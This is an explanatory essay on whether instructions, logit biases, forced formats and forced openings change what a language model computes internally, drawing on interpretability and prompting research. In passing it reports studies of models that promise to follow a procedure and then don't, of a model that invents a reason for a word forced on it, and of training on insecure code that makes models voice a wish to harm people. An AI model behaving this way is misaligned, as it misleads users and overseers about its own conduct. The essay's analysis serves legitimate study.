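# Do instructions and output biases control what a language model computes?

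## The claim, and how a language model turns text into text

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by producing a likely next piece, then another. People who want such a model to behave in a certain way, but cannot retrain it, can either write instructions or adjust the output. Instructions go in a request or in a system prompt, which is text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Adjusting the output means altering the scores that the model gives to possible next words or forcing the answer into a fixed format. Between input and output, the model computes with long lists of numbers that nobody reads directly, and researchers disagree about how far an instruction controls that computation. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ask whether system prompts shift the probability of a few words at the output or restructure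 what the model computes before it gets there.

Suppose a model has the system prompt "Do not mention spiders." A user asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the model answers "Eight." The answer obeys the instruction, but the model probably had to work out which animal the user meant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of nearly the same question, without the prohibition, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the model's internal trace of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, which shows that a concept can affect the answer even when the word for it doesn't appear in the text.

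### One forward pass

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. This vector starts a running total, called the residual stream, at the token's position. The model then passes the whole text through a stack of layers, each of which reads from the stream and adds to it.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that at the end of the user's question the model can fetch what it has computed at "webs" and at "legs". Attention in these models looks only backwards. An instruction at the start of the conversation is therefore within reach of every later position, while the vectors at the instruction's own positions come out the same whatever the user goes on to ask. The other part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. If *h*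 is the vector at one position before a layer, the vector after it is

*h*′ = *h* + *a* + *m*

where *a* is what attention brings in and *m* is what the feed-forward network computes. Researchers call the vector at one position after one layer a hidden state, or an activation.

At the bottom of the stack the residual stream encodes little more than which token stands at that position. At the top, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix and obtains a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a score *z* for how well that token would come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

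*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again on the longer text. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, emphasizes this loop. A model of this type computes only which token follows a given context, but each new token makes a new context, so the process can continue indefinitely and earlier output influences later output.

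Much research on hidden states assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the concept is more strongly present the further a hidden state extends along that direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, one vector can carry many concepts at once because the model uses far more directions than the vector has entries and activates only a few of them at a time. Researchers have found such encodings for concepts ranging from the length of a line in characters to the recognition that a conversation is a test. Just before the model writes "Eight", a single hidden state could therefore hold the animal, the number, the form of the question and the prohibition.

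### Two meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has two meanings in this field, which apply at different points in the process. A logit bias is a number that someone adds to a token's logit from outside the model, after the last layer has run. Adding *b* multiplies the token's odds by exp(*b*), and a large negative *b* effectively bans the token. The deployer in the spider case could drop the system prompt and instead ban the tokens that spell "spider". The ban would not change the forward pass that produced the logits, since that pass is already over. It could affect later computation only when the substitute token is fed back as input.

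The other meaning is a tendency the model acquired in training, such as favouring one group of job applicants. A clearer name for this is "learned leaning". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an example in *The Persona Selection Model*. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in writing that the sum was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong leaning towards "No" on yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. A logit bias against the token "No" would remove the word but not the leaning, which is in the weights, the numbers set during training and used in every forward pass.

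### The argument that control is superficial

One argument concludes that people who prompt models, or adjust their output, control only the surface. It runs as follows.

1. People control a model by giving it text or by adjusting its output.
2. The model computes with vectors, which are neither text nor output.
3. Many different internal processes can produce the same text.
4. Text that complies with an instruction therefore does not show that the instruction controlled the process behind it.
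5. Such control is therefore superficial: it changes what the model writes and leaves untouched how the model arrives there.

The opening premise accurately describes everyday use. Researchers with access to a model's internals can add a vector to its hidden states during a run (steering), but ordinary users and most deployers cannot. The model does compute with vectors, because it is built that way. The argument is also right that many processes can produce the same text. A model could reach "Eight" by identifying a spider and recalling how many legs it has, or by directly associating webs and legs with the number, without identifying an animal. Such shortcuts have caused problems in practice. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that some tests of multi-step question answering let models succeed without the intended reasoning.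 The argument is therefore right that an answer can follow an instruction without proving that the model's computation did, which matters to anyone who judges a system prompt only by reading answers.

However, it does not follow that control is superficial, because something can happen in the computation without showing in the text. To reach that conclusion, the argument has to treat text and vectors as separate, so that whatever someone applies as text stays outside the computation. For instructions, this is false. The model turns the words of a system prompt into vectors at the first layer, exactly as it does with the user's question, and later positions can attend to them from then on, so an instruction is an input to the computation. The separation does hold for a logit bias, at least within one forward pass, and some of the argument's appeal may come from failing to distinguish logit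 biases from instructions.

Outputs alone can show that an instruction changed the computation. Kim and colleagues gave three small open models the same sentence pairs, claims and questions under different prompts, keeping the weights and decoding procedure fixed. For instance, one prompt stressed whether the first sentence supports the second, and another stressed whether the two conflict. The prompts changed which labels the models chose and which evidence they cited. Kim and colleagues measured only outputs, but a prompt can affect the logits only through hidden states, so any systematic difference in their results must have passed through the computation. The most literal version of the superficial view, that the computation is untouched, therefore fails whenever an instruction changes the text at all. But we can't tell from outputs alone where the change took place. A prompt that stresses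 conflict might alter how the model compares two sentences, or it might leave the comparison alone and bias the choice of label at the end.

Changing a model's hidden states is not enough to show control, since a spelling mistake in the prompt also changes them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a parallel point about models controlling their own representations. They do so trivially, because their weights determine those representations, so the interesting question is how far explicit instructions or incentives can modulate them. Someone who holds the superficial view can therefore give up the literal version and keep a better one, that the instruction enters the vectors but the reasoning that matters goes on as before. The architecture alone cannot refute that version, so testing it requires experiments.

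### What would count as control

People tend to lump together three outcomes when they say that a model "followed" an instruction. Output compliance means the visible text satisfies the instruction. Internal control means the instruction changes the computation that produces the text, in the way the instruction specifies. A lasting change of dispositions means the model still behaves differently after the instruction is removed.

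The phrase "in the way the instruction asks" matters because some instructions concern only the output, while others concern the process that produces it. "Do not mention spiders" is a request about words. A model that uses the concept of a spider to reach eight, and then writes only "Eight", has done everything the deployer wanted, and finding the concept in its hidden states would not be evidence of disobedience. An employer who writes "Do not take the applicant's sex into account" is making a request about the process. A model that has learned to favour men could write assessments that never mention sex and still rank the candidates by it, so compliant text is very little evidence that the model followed the instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) draws a related distinction between "what compliance", a correct outcome, and "how compliance", following the procedure the user laid down.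 It studies AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then do not. That failure shows up in behaviour, but internal control is harder to check because the process may not be visible in behaviour in any single case.

An instruction can also affect the computation in the opposite way from what was intended. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that telling a model to ignore a concept left the concept more active than giving no instruction, though much less active than telling the model to think about it. In the spider case, the prohibition itself contains the word "spiders", so a trace of the concept in the hidden states might come from the prohibition rather than the question about legs. A fair test would need a comparison prompt that names spiders without forbidding them.

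Lasting change normally comes from training, which rewrites the weights, whereas a prompt's direct influence ends with the conversation. Marks and colleagues nonetheless describe both as ways of conditioning a text predictor, which means making some continuations more probable given the preceding text. They point out that a rudimentary assistant needs no further training. In work from 2021, researchers gave a model fourteen sample conversations and let it continue the pattern. They also cite a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that traits such as sycophancy correspond to directions in the hidden states, and that both system prompts and training data move a model along those directions. If that holds generally, a prompt can produce, for one conversation, some of the changes that training makes permanent.

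The prompts used in training can also affect what a model learns. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues note that the same code no longer has this effect when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They still consider it too strong to say that all further training amounts to conditioning.

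### The mask

People suspected that chatbots' manners were superficial before most of these measurements were made. On 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. One was labeled "GPT-3". The other, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", held a small smiley-face mask. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards answers people prefer. According to Know Your Meme, the drawing was a reply to a remark that people had "modified GPT-3 to be understandable". *Meme in AI*, a message on a linguistics mailing list, gives the usual interpretation that the mask is "only a superficial alteration". According to the RLHF Book, a version from February 2023 matched each part of the figure to a stage of training. The drawing was therefore about training from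 the start, and applying it to system prompts extends its original meaning.

*Simulators* had already described the general text predictor in September 2022, and expressed doubt that there was any agent behind the roles such a predictor plays. In it, janus compared a GPT model to the laws of physics, which produce events without wanting them.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions, from a monster with aims of its own to a neutral engine that merely runs characters, and give evidence on both sides. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a software file, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent pursuing goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message to continue, in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome that led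 to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, which a neutral engine should not do. Across many variants of the experiment, the version of the model without the later training typically split about evenly. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much. Comparing instructions to a mask is misleading in one respect, because a system prompt feeds into the computation from the first layer, whereas a mask leaves the face beneath it unchanged.

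### Three answers and what each predicts

Usama and Chang turned the dispute into three hypotheses about layers. The shallow hypothesis is that a system prompt modifies only the first and last two or three layers. The deep hypothesis is that it modifies every layer about equally. The layer-selective hypothesis is that it modifies particular layers, depending on the type of instruction and the model family. Their measurements on 17 models favoured the layer-selective hypothesis. The wider question of control has three parallel answers, and the spider case shows how they differ.

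If control is superficial, runs with and without the prohibition should look nearly alike through the middle layers. The model should identify the animal equally strongly in both, and the runs should diverge only shortly before the model outputs a token. Researchers can test this with activation patching, in which they replace hidden states in one run with those from another and observe the output. Suppose a researcher takes the middle-layer states at the answering position from the run without the prohibition and puts them into the run with it. If control is superficial, the model should still avoid the word, because its last layers can use information from the system prompt's positions, where the prohibition appears. Usama and Chang add that this matters for safety, because if prompts affect only shallow layers or the final scores, a sufficiently clever input should be able to bypass them.

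If the control is deep, the same replacement should disrupt the model's compliance, and hostile wording should be less likely to override the instruction. The employer's prompt would also stop the applicant's sex from influencing the ranking, as intended, and a researcher who altered the model's internal record of the applicant's sex would see no change in the result. Decoding the instruction from every layer would not be enough to establish deep control. Usama and Chang found that a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt at every layer, including layers where the prompt had changed the overall pattern of hidden states very little.

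According to the selective answer, instructions affect some processes more than others. A prohibition might change the choice of words but not the identification of the animal, while an instruction to adopt a character might change much more. This is perhaps the most natural expectation for a system with many partly separate processes, but almost any mixed result would fit it. It can be tested only if someone states beforehand which processes each instruction should affect. Counting the altered layers is not enough, because an instruction can change much of the computation without changing the process it was meant to change.

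## Biasing the output: altered token scores, forced formats and forced openings

The claim that control is superficial is easiest to defend for controls that act after the model has finished computing. The simplest of these is a logit bias. If the model gives token *i* the logit *z*ᵢ and someone adds *b*ᵢ to it, the software picks the next token according to

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)

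Suppose there are three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Banning the first token, equivalent to a bias of minus infinity, raises the other two to about 0.73 and 0.27. The second token remains about 2.7 times as likely as the third. A milder bias of −1 on the first token would instead give the first two tokens probabilities of about 0.42 each and the third about 0.16.

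A ban leaves the hidden states at that step unchanged, which limits what it can achieve. Suppose the three tokens are "spider", "arachnid" and "insect". Banning "spider" makes "arachnid" the most likely choice, because whatever in the hidden state raised the score of "spider" also raised the score of its synonym. Claude Haiku 4.5, which leans towards "No" on simple sums, might likewise begin with "Incorrect" if "No" were banned.

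### The chosen token returns as input

The picture changes one step later, when the software appends the chosen token to the text and the model reads it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how much a single token can matter. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, a fixed context, appended one token from a chosen place in the model's own ranking, and recorded how uncertain the model then was about the token after that. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is close to zero when the model is nearly sure what comes next. They compared it with the surprise of the appended token, *S* = −log *p*, and found a roughly linear relation, where *H*′ is the entropy after the token:

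(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

The model's uncertainty about the next token rose after a token that was more surprising than expected. The slope *a* was similar in chats and in web text. In chats *β* was strongly negative, so uncertainty fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

In the three-token example, *H* is about 0.83. The first token would have had a surprise of 0.41. The second, which the ban promotes, has a surprise of 1.41, because surprise is measured against the model's own prediction, which did not include the ban. If the relation holds here, the substitution should leave the model less sure of what to write next than the first token would have. The effect runs at least partly through hidden states. Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions that track how surprising the latest token was, and when they steered the model towards higher surprise,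 its output became more uncertain. A ban can therefore alter later computation in ways that the person who imposed it did not choose.

### Forced formats

Software that passes a model's answer to another program usually needs the answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, a notation for labelled fields. Constrained decoding guarantees the format. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a procedure in which a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that a formal grammar allows next, and the software removes all the others. This is the same operation as a ban, applied to every disallowed token and recalculated at each step.

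Banning tokens at one step preserves the relative odds of the remaining tokens, but a series of bans can change the relative odds of whole texts. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar for strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. The grammar allows 17 strings, 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. If the model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings, sampling from its distribution restricted to the valid ones would produce 00000 one time in 17. Masking invalid tokens at each step produces it half the time, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask permits only more 0s.

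The exact correction appears in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026). Let *h*(*y*) be the probability that the model, left to itself, would complete the partial text *y* into a valid one. The next token *v* should then have the probability

*p*(*v* | *y*) · *h*(*yv*) / *h*(*y*)

In the example, *h* is 1/16 after a 0, 1 after a 1, and 17/32 before either digit is chosen. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability ½ × (1/16) / (17/32), which is 1/17. Ordinary masking in effect treats *h* as equal for all allowed tokens.

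Computing *h* requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which approximates the correct distribution, and several groups have since tried other sampling methods. These methods leave the model's own distribution unchanged and try to sample from it faithfully. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask in place, which changes the weights.

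Much of this work assumes that models reason worse in a forced format mainly because of distorted sampling. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested that assumption in *The Format Tax*. They gave six open models questions in mathematics, science and logic, asked for the answers in one of four formats, and ran the same prompts with and without the mask. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask accounted for 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Masking lowered accuracy by more than the average in some cases. On competition mathematics in JSON, Qwen3-32B lost about 7 points without the mask and 13 with it.

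This fits poorly with the superficial view. The instruction to write JSON caused most of the drop in performance, rather than the mask, which acts on the output. The instruction concerned only presentation, yet it made the models worse at the problems. That doesn't establish where the harm occurred, since asking for JSON may also change how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Most of the newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested did no worse when asked for a specific format. Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that such results depend on how hard the problems are. On 100 difficult competition problems, a long JSON template with fields for the approach, the steps and the answer barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's score but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same content, so the length of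 the instructions explains only a small part of the loss.

Fan explains the loss of accuracy as reasoning and formatting competing for limited capacity. But much of Haiku's loss has a simpler explanation, which is that its answers hit the token limit. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for competition, because its 28-point loss persisted when the token limit was four times as high. Both models recovered most of their accuracy when they reasoned in free text before writing the JSON. "Capacity" can't simply mean skill at mathematics, though, because Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same without the template.

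The harshest condition in Fan's tests was a forced function call, which requires the model to submit its answer as inputs to a program. Under this condition, GPT-4o-mini left out its written reasoning and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text. The constraint applied only to the form of the output, but it clearly changed how the model reached its answers, because it removed the text in which the model would have worked them out.

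Constraints can also help. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that small models benefit more than large ones when the constraint matches the code the task calls for.

### Forced openings

Some interfaces let a developer write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then continues. The model processes this forced opening, or prefill, as input, although it looks like output to a reader. The prefill's tokens pass through every layer, just as the tokens of the user's question do, so a prefill gives the developer far more influence over later computation than a logit bias does. It doesn't change the hidden states at the user's question, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

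An experiment by Jack Lindsey in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* shows that these earlier states can still affect a model's later answers. He gave Claude models a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident. In other runs, Lindsey added a vector for the forced word to the hidden states at the positions of the sentence, before the word appeared. He made the vector by recording the hidden states when the model was asked to talk about that word, then subtracting the average for 100 other words. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had meant the word, and in the published examples it made up a reason for having thought of it.

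Lindsey used 50 random sentence-word pairs and had another Claude model judge whether each reply disavowed the word. He compared the results with runs that had no added vector and runs with a vector for some other word. Adding the right vector after the forced word did not similarly reduce disavowals, so the concept had to be present beforehand. The effect was strongest when the vector was added slightly past the middle of the model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in disavowals, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

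When asked, the model most likely compares the forced word with a record of what it had been about to say. Forcing the word changed the transcript but not that record. Lindsey himself acknowledges most of the reasons for caution. He used very few prompt templates, models never encounter such injected vectors in training, and a vector extracted for "bread" may carry other meanings too. His comparison between models also takes the best result over many layers and strengths, which makes finding an effect somewhat more likely. The result also doesn't require general self-knowledge, since a narrow circuit that checks whether a word fits earlier predictions would produce it.

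Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B without constructing a concept vector. They asked the model to think of a food, forced its answer to begin "Haggis is", and told it to report whether someone had supplied that opening. They then replaced what attention had stored at the user's question with what it would have stored for a request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model's probability of reporting a forced opening ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, which suggests the model makes the comparison only when it has to report.

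The forced opening also affected the text that followed. Over roughly the next 300 tokens, the model's predictions were less certain when "Haggis is" followed the open question than when it followed the request for haggis, and the same held for all eight topics tested. The version of the model from before chat training showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because it had no topic planned and the opening narrowed the options.

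If a model's earlier preference survives a forced opening, it may also pull the answer back towards that preference. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) looked for this with low-stakes choices, such as independent games or blockbusters. They kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings, then inserted text favouring the other option. The inserted text was reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a whole earlier reply. When asked afterwards whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions and never disowned unaltered text. These rates are probably low estimates, because the model had to answer without reasoning first. With the most effective questioning, it identified 95% of the inserted reasoning.

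Noticing an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. When the inserted text was an earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the text as foreign. When the insertion was a forced opening, the model identified it but still followed it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion in 12%.

A model can also follow a forced opening while its hidden states register a conflict. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with the J-lens, a tool that scores a hidden state by the words it would on average make the model say. The researchers found which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then forced its answer to open with the other one. Immediately after the opening named that option, the lens showed a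 strong "BUT", although the text contained no such objection. The signal was much weaker when the opening named the preferred option or stated a wrong fact. The model went on to argue for the forced option in 88% of cases and stopped writing in 11%. When the opening instead stated a factual error or attributed a plainly wrong preference to someone else, the model argued for the forced statement only 3% of the time.

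The "BUT" readout does not show that the conflict influenced anything the model wrote. It does mean that the model's fluent argument for the forced option is poor evidence that its preference had changed.

### Where the superficial claim holds

A logit bias does not change what the model computes at the step where it applies, and forcing a word does not change what the model computed before that word. The effect on later computation depends on how the control changes the text the model reads next. Banning a word that has a close synonym probably changes little, while a format that leaves no room for written reasoning can completely change how the model reaches its answer. Developers can also use output controls to shape that process, for example by requiring the model to write its reasoning before it fills in the answer.

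Output biases are much weaker at removing something the model already uses. An employer could ban every word that refers to an applicant's sex, but the model could still rank applicants by sex, and the ban might only hide words that would have alerted a reader. Forcing the assessment to open with a promise to judge on experience alone would at least make the model process that promise. The employer would still need to test whether this changed the ranking, because the information from the application would remain available at earlier positions.

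## How an instruction enters the hidden states

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes the system prompt, the user's message and the answer so far as one sequence of tokens. It has no separate channel for the system prompt, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). Any authority the system prompt has over the user's message must therefore come from training.

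Each layer has several attention heads, which independently look up information at other positions. At each position, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head brings to the current position.

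In the spider case, the tokens of "Do not mention spiders" therefore produce keys and values at every layer. By the higher layers, the last token has already incorporated information from the earlier ones, so its value could represent the whole prohibition.

### One attention head

Let *q* be the query at the current position, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ the key and value at position *j*, and *d* the number of entries in a key. The head gives each position the weight

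*e*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

and outputs the weighted average of the values:

output = Σⱼ *e*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *e*ⱼ

Now separate the instruction's positions from all the others, and let *w* be the instruction's share of the total weight. If the vectors entering the head at the other positions are the same with and without the instruction, then

output = *w* × (instruction part) + (1 − *w*) × (what the head would have read without it)

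where the instruction part is the weighted average of the values at the instruction's positions alone. This holds because the instruction adds terms to the total but leaves every other *e*ⱼ as it was. All the other positions lose the same fraction of their influence, and the proportions between them stay the same.

Suppose "webs" has weight 3 and value (4, 0), and "legs" has weight 1 and value (0, 4). Without an instruction, the head outputs ¾ × (4, 0) + ¼ × (0, 4) = (3, 1). Now add a one-token instruction with weight 1 and value (−2, 6). Its share *w* of the total weight is 1/5, and the output becomes 0.2 × (−2, 6) + 0.8 × (3, 1) = (2, 2). The instruction changes the output, but the head still gives "webs" three times as much weight as "legs".

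Petrov and colleagues derived this result for prefix-tuning, in which developers train a few vectors and place them before the text at every layer. Ordinary prompts are a special case of prefix-tuning. If the prefix is a single vector, the instruction part is the same whatever the user writes, and only *w* varies. With a longer prefix, the instruction part can vary too, but it varied little for the trained prefixes they examined.

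The condition that the inputs stay unchanged holds in the first layer, except that a prefix shifts the position numbers. Petrov and colleagues confirmed on LLaMA that a prefix did not alter the first layer's relative attention over the rest of the text. If a first-layer head attends more to "webs" than to "legs" at some position, no earlier system prompt can reverse that.

The value of *w* does not measure control. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) describes models that solved a problem, then failed it when the prompt added a constraint their original solution had already met. The models tended to give the constraint a larger share of their attention in the cases they failed. In the equation, a larger *w* leaves less weight for the problem itself, which might explain the failures, but the finding is only a correlation.

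### What changes in deeper layers

The condition no longer holds in the second layer, because the instruction has already changed the vectors that enter it. This result would give the superficial view considerable support if language models had only one layer.

To extend the example above by one layer, suppose the next layer's query is the first head's output, two earlier positions have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we ignore the factor √*d*. Without the instruction, the query (3, 1) gives these keys scores of 3 and 1, so the second head gives the first position about 7.4 times as much weight as the second. With the instruction, the query is (2, 2), so both keys score 2 and the positions get equal weight. The instruction therefore changes the relative weights in the second head, although it could not change them in the first.

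Petrov and colleagues derive the general form for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let *t*ᵢ be the first layer's output at position *i* without the prefix, *μ* the prefix's contribution, and *α*ᵢ the prefix's share of attention at that position. *H* combines the second layer's query and key matrices. Up to a constant factor, the score that position *i* gives position *j* in the second layer is then

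(1 − *α*ᵢ)(1 − *α*ⱼ) *t*ᵢᵀ*Ht*ⱼ + *α*ᵢ(1 − *α*ⱼ) *μ*ᵀ*Ht*ⱼ + (1 − *α*ᵢ)*α*ⱼ *t*ᵢᵀ*Hμ* + *α*ᵢ*α*ⱼ *μ*ᵀ*Hμ*

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The second lets the prefix raise or lower the attention that position *j* receives, depending on what is at that position. An instruction to disregard an applicant's sex could in principle make second-layer heads attend less to the words that reveal it. Retraining the weights would be more flexible, because it can change how each pair of positions interacts, whereas each term the prefix adds depends on at most one position in the text. Real models also have feed-forward networks between the attention layers, which complicate the effect.

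Petrov and colleagues used very small models to test the practical limits. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Retraining all the weights reached 85% accuracy, but training a prefix reached 0%. But when a one-layer model had learned four tasks and had no indication of which one to perform, a prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

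Adding layers helped with some new tasks but not others. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on a combination of two of them, sorting the digits and adding one to each, but only 1% on an unfamiliar counting task. A small adjustment to the weights of a 4-layer model, with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix, reached 92% on the counting task.

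Petrov and colleagues suggest that the one-layer model works out all four answers in parallel and the prefix influences which one it outputs. This is close to what the better version of the superficial view predicts, in which the reasoning stays the same and the instruction selects a result. But a one-layer model has no later attention for the prefix to affect, so this is weak evidence about large models. Petrov and colleagues also leave open how far their limits apply to large models. They later showed that, for some choices of weights, prefixes can make a transformer approximate any function from one sequence to another.

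In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) identify a related limit without relying on the attention formula. They treat a pretrained network as a predictor that has learned a range of tasks, and a prompt as evidence about which task it faces. On this account, no prompt is sufficient for some target tasks, which require changing the network's weights. Their experiments cover both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network.

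An instruction that can only call on a model's existing skills could still determine how the model reaches its answer, if the model has more than one way of doing so. If the employer's model already has a way of ranking applicants that does not use their sex, a prompt might select it, but these results suggest that rewording the prompt is unlikely to create one that the model lacks.

### A context as a temporary change to the weights

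*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that, within one layer, a context has exactly the same effect as a particular change to the weights of the feed-forward network. Prompting therefore affects the computation in a way that is closer to training than it looks, even though only training changes the weights themselves.

Let *a* be the vector that attention delivers to the current position without the instruction, and *a*′ the vector it delivers with it. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. Dherin and colleagues looked for a change Δ*W* that makes the network treat *a* as it would have treated *a*′, so that (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*′. Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

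Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* confirms this, because *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖² and cancels the denominator, leaving *W*(*a*′ − *a*). The formula requires only that *a* is not zero. This simple version leaves out the residual stream, which carries the earlier vector past the layer. When Dherin and colleagues include it, the equivalent change also has a second part, a vector added to the layer's output that is similar to the vectors researchers use for steering.

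In the numerical example, *a* is (3, 1) and *a*′ is (2, 2), so *a*′ − *a* is (−1, 1) and ‖*a*‖² is 10. If *W* leaves vectors unchanged, Δ*W* has the rows (−0.3, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.1), and *W* + Δ*W* turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). The rows of Δ*W* are multiples of each other, so it is a rank-one matrix. It affects only the part of an input that lies along *a*, so *W* + Δ*W* leaves a vector at right angles to *a*, such as (1, −3), unchanged.

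The model never makes this change to its weights. Dherin and colleagues call it "implicit" because it belongs to a different computation that would give the same output. Since the same step of the computation can be described as an effect of the text or as a change in the weights, text doesn't act at a shallower level than weights do. But the equivalence holds for any context and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it cannot show that an instruction does what its author wants.

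Unlike a weight change from training, Δ*W* differs from token to token because its formula contains *a*, so in general no single change to the weights reproduces a context exactly. A single change can still come close. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to as many as 100 query tokens in a one-layer model, and the more tokens they used, the better it worked on other tokens.

They also checked the exact formula in a 10-layer transformer, where runs with the context and runs with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. All their experiments used models trained on linear regression, a simple problem of fitting numbers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves models trained on language to future work. The algebra should hold for those models too, but neither work measures the weight change that a real instruction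 produces.

### Instructions as vectors

If later positions take in an instruction through attention, the model's answer should stop depending on the instruction's own tokens after some layer. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) looks for that layer in Llama models by patching the hidden states at an instruction's keyword. The patch often changed the answer up to a certain layer and rarely did after it, presumably because later positions had already taken in the relevant information.

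In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues tried to extract what those positions hold. Both groups found that when a prompt contains examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, the model forms a vector that represents the task. Hendel's group called it a task vector, and Todd's called it a function vector. Adding or inserting this vector into a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

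An instruction and a set of examples for the same task do not seem to produce the same vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts function vectors from both written instructions and examples. The two kinds of vector depended on different attention heads, with some overlap, and using both together brought benefits that one alone did not. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) focuses more on what prompting styles have in common. It tests 13 models and finds that the output of some heads, when translated into vocabulary words, names the task. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, one such word was "cities".

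Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, applied the idea to instructions about the form of an answer. They took requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and made a second version of each that also asked for JSON. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of both versions, subtracted the one without the instruction from the one with it, and averaged the differences over many requests. Scaled to length one, this average is a direction *u*. On a new request with hidden state *h*, they added *cu* at one layer and at every position, where

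*c* = *z̄* − *h* · *u*

and *z̄* is how far hidden states extend along *u*, on average, when the instruction is present. If they typically reach 10 and the new one reaches 4, then *c* is 6.

The tests used four small open models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) and prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering only in lowercase. Without a written instruction, about 10% of answers met the format requirement by accident. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%. With the written instruction, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time, and adding the vector noticeably improved compliance in two of the four. A single vector at a single layer therefore carries part of a format instruction, but much less than the text does.

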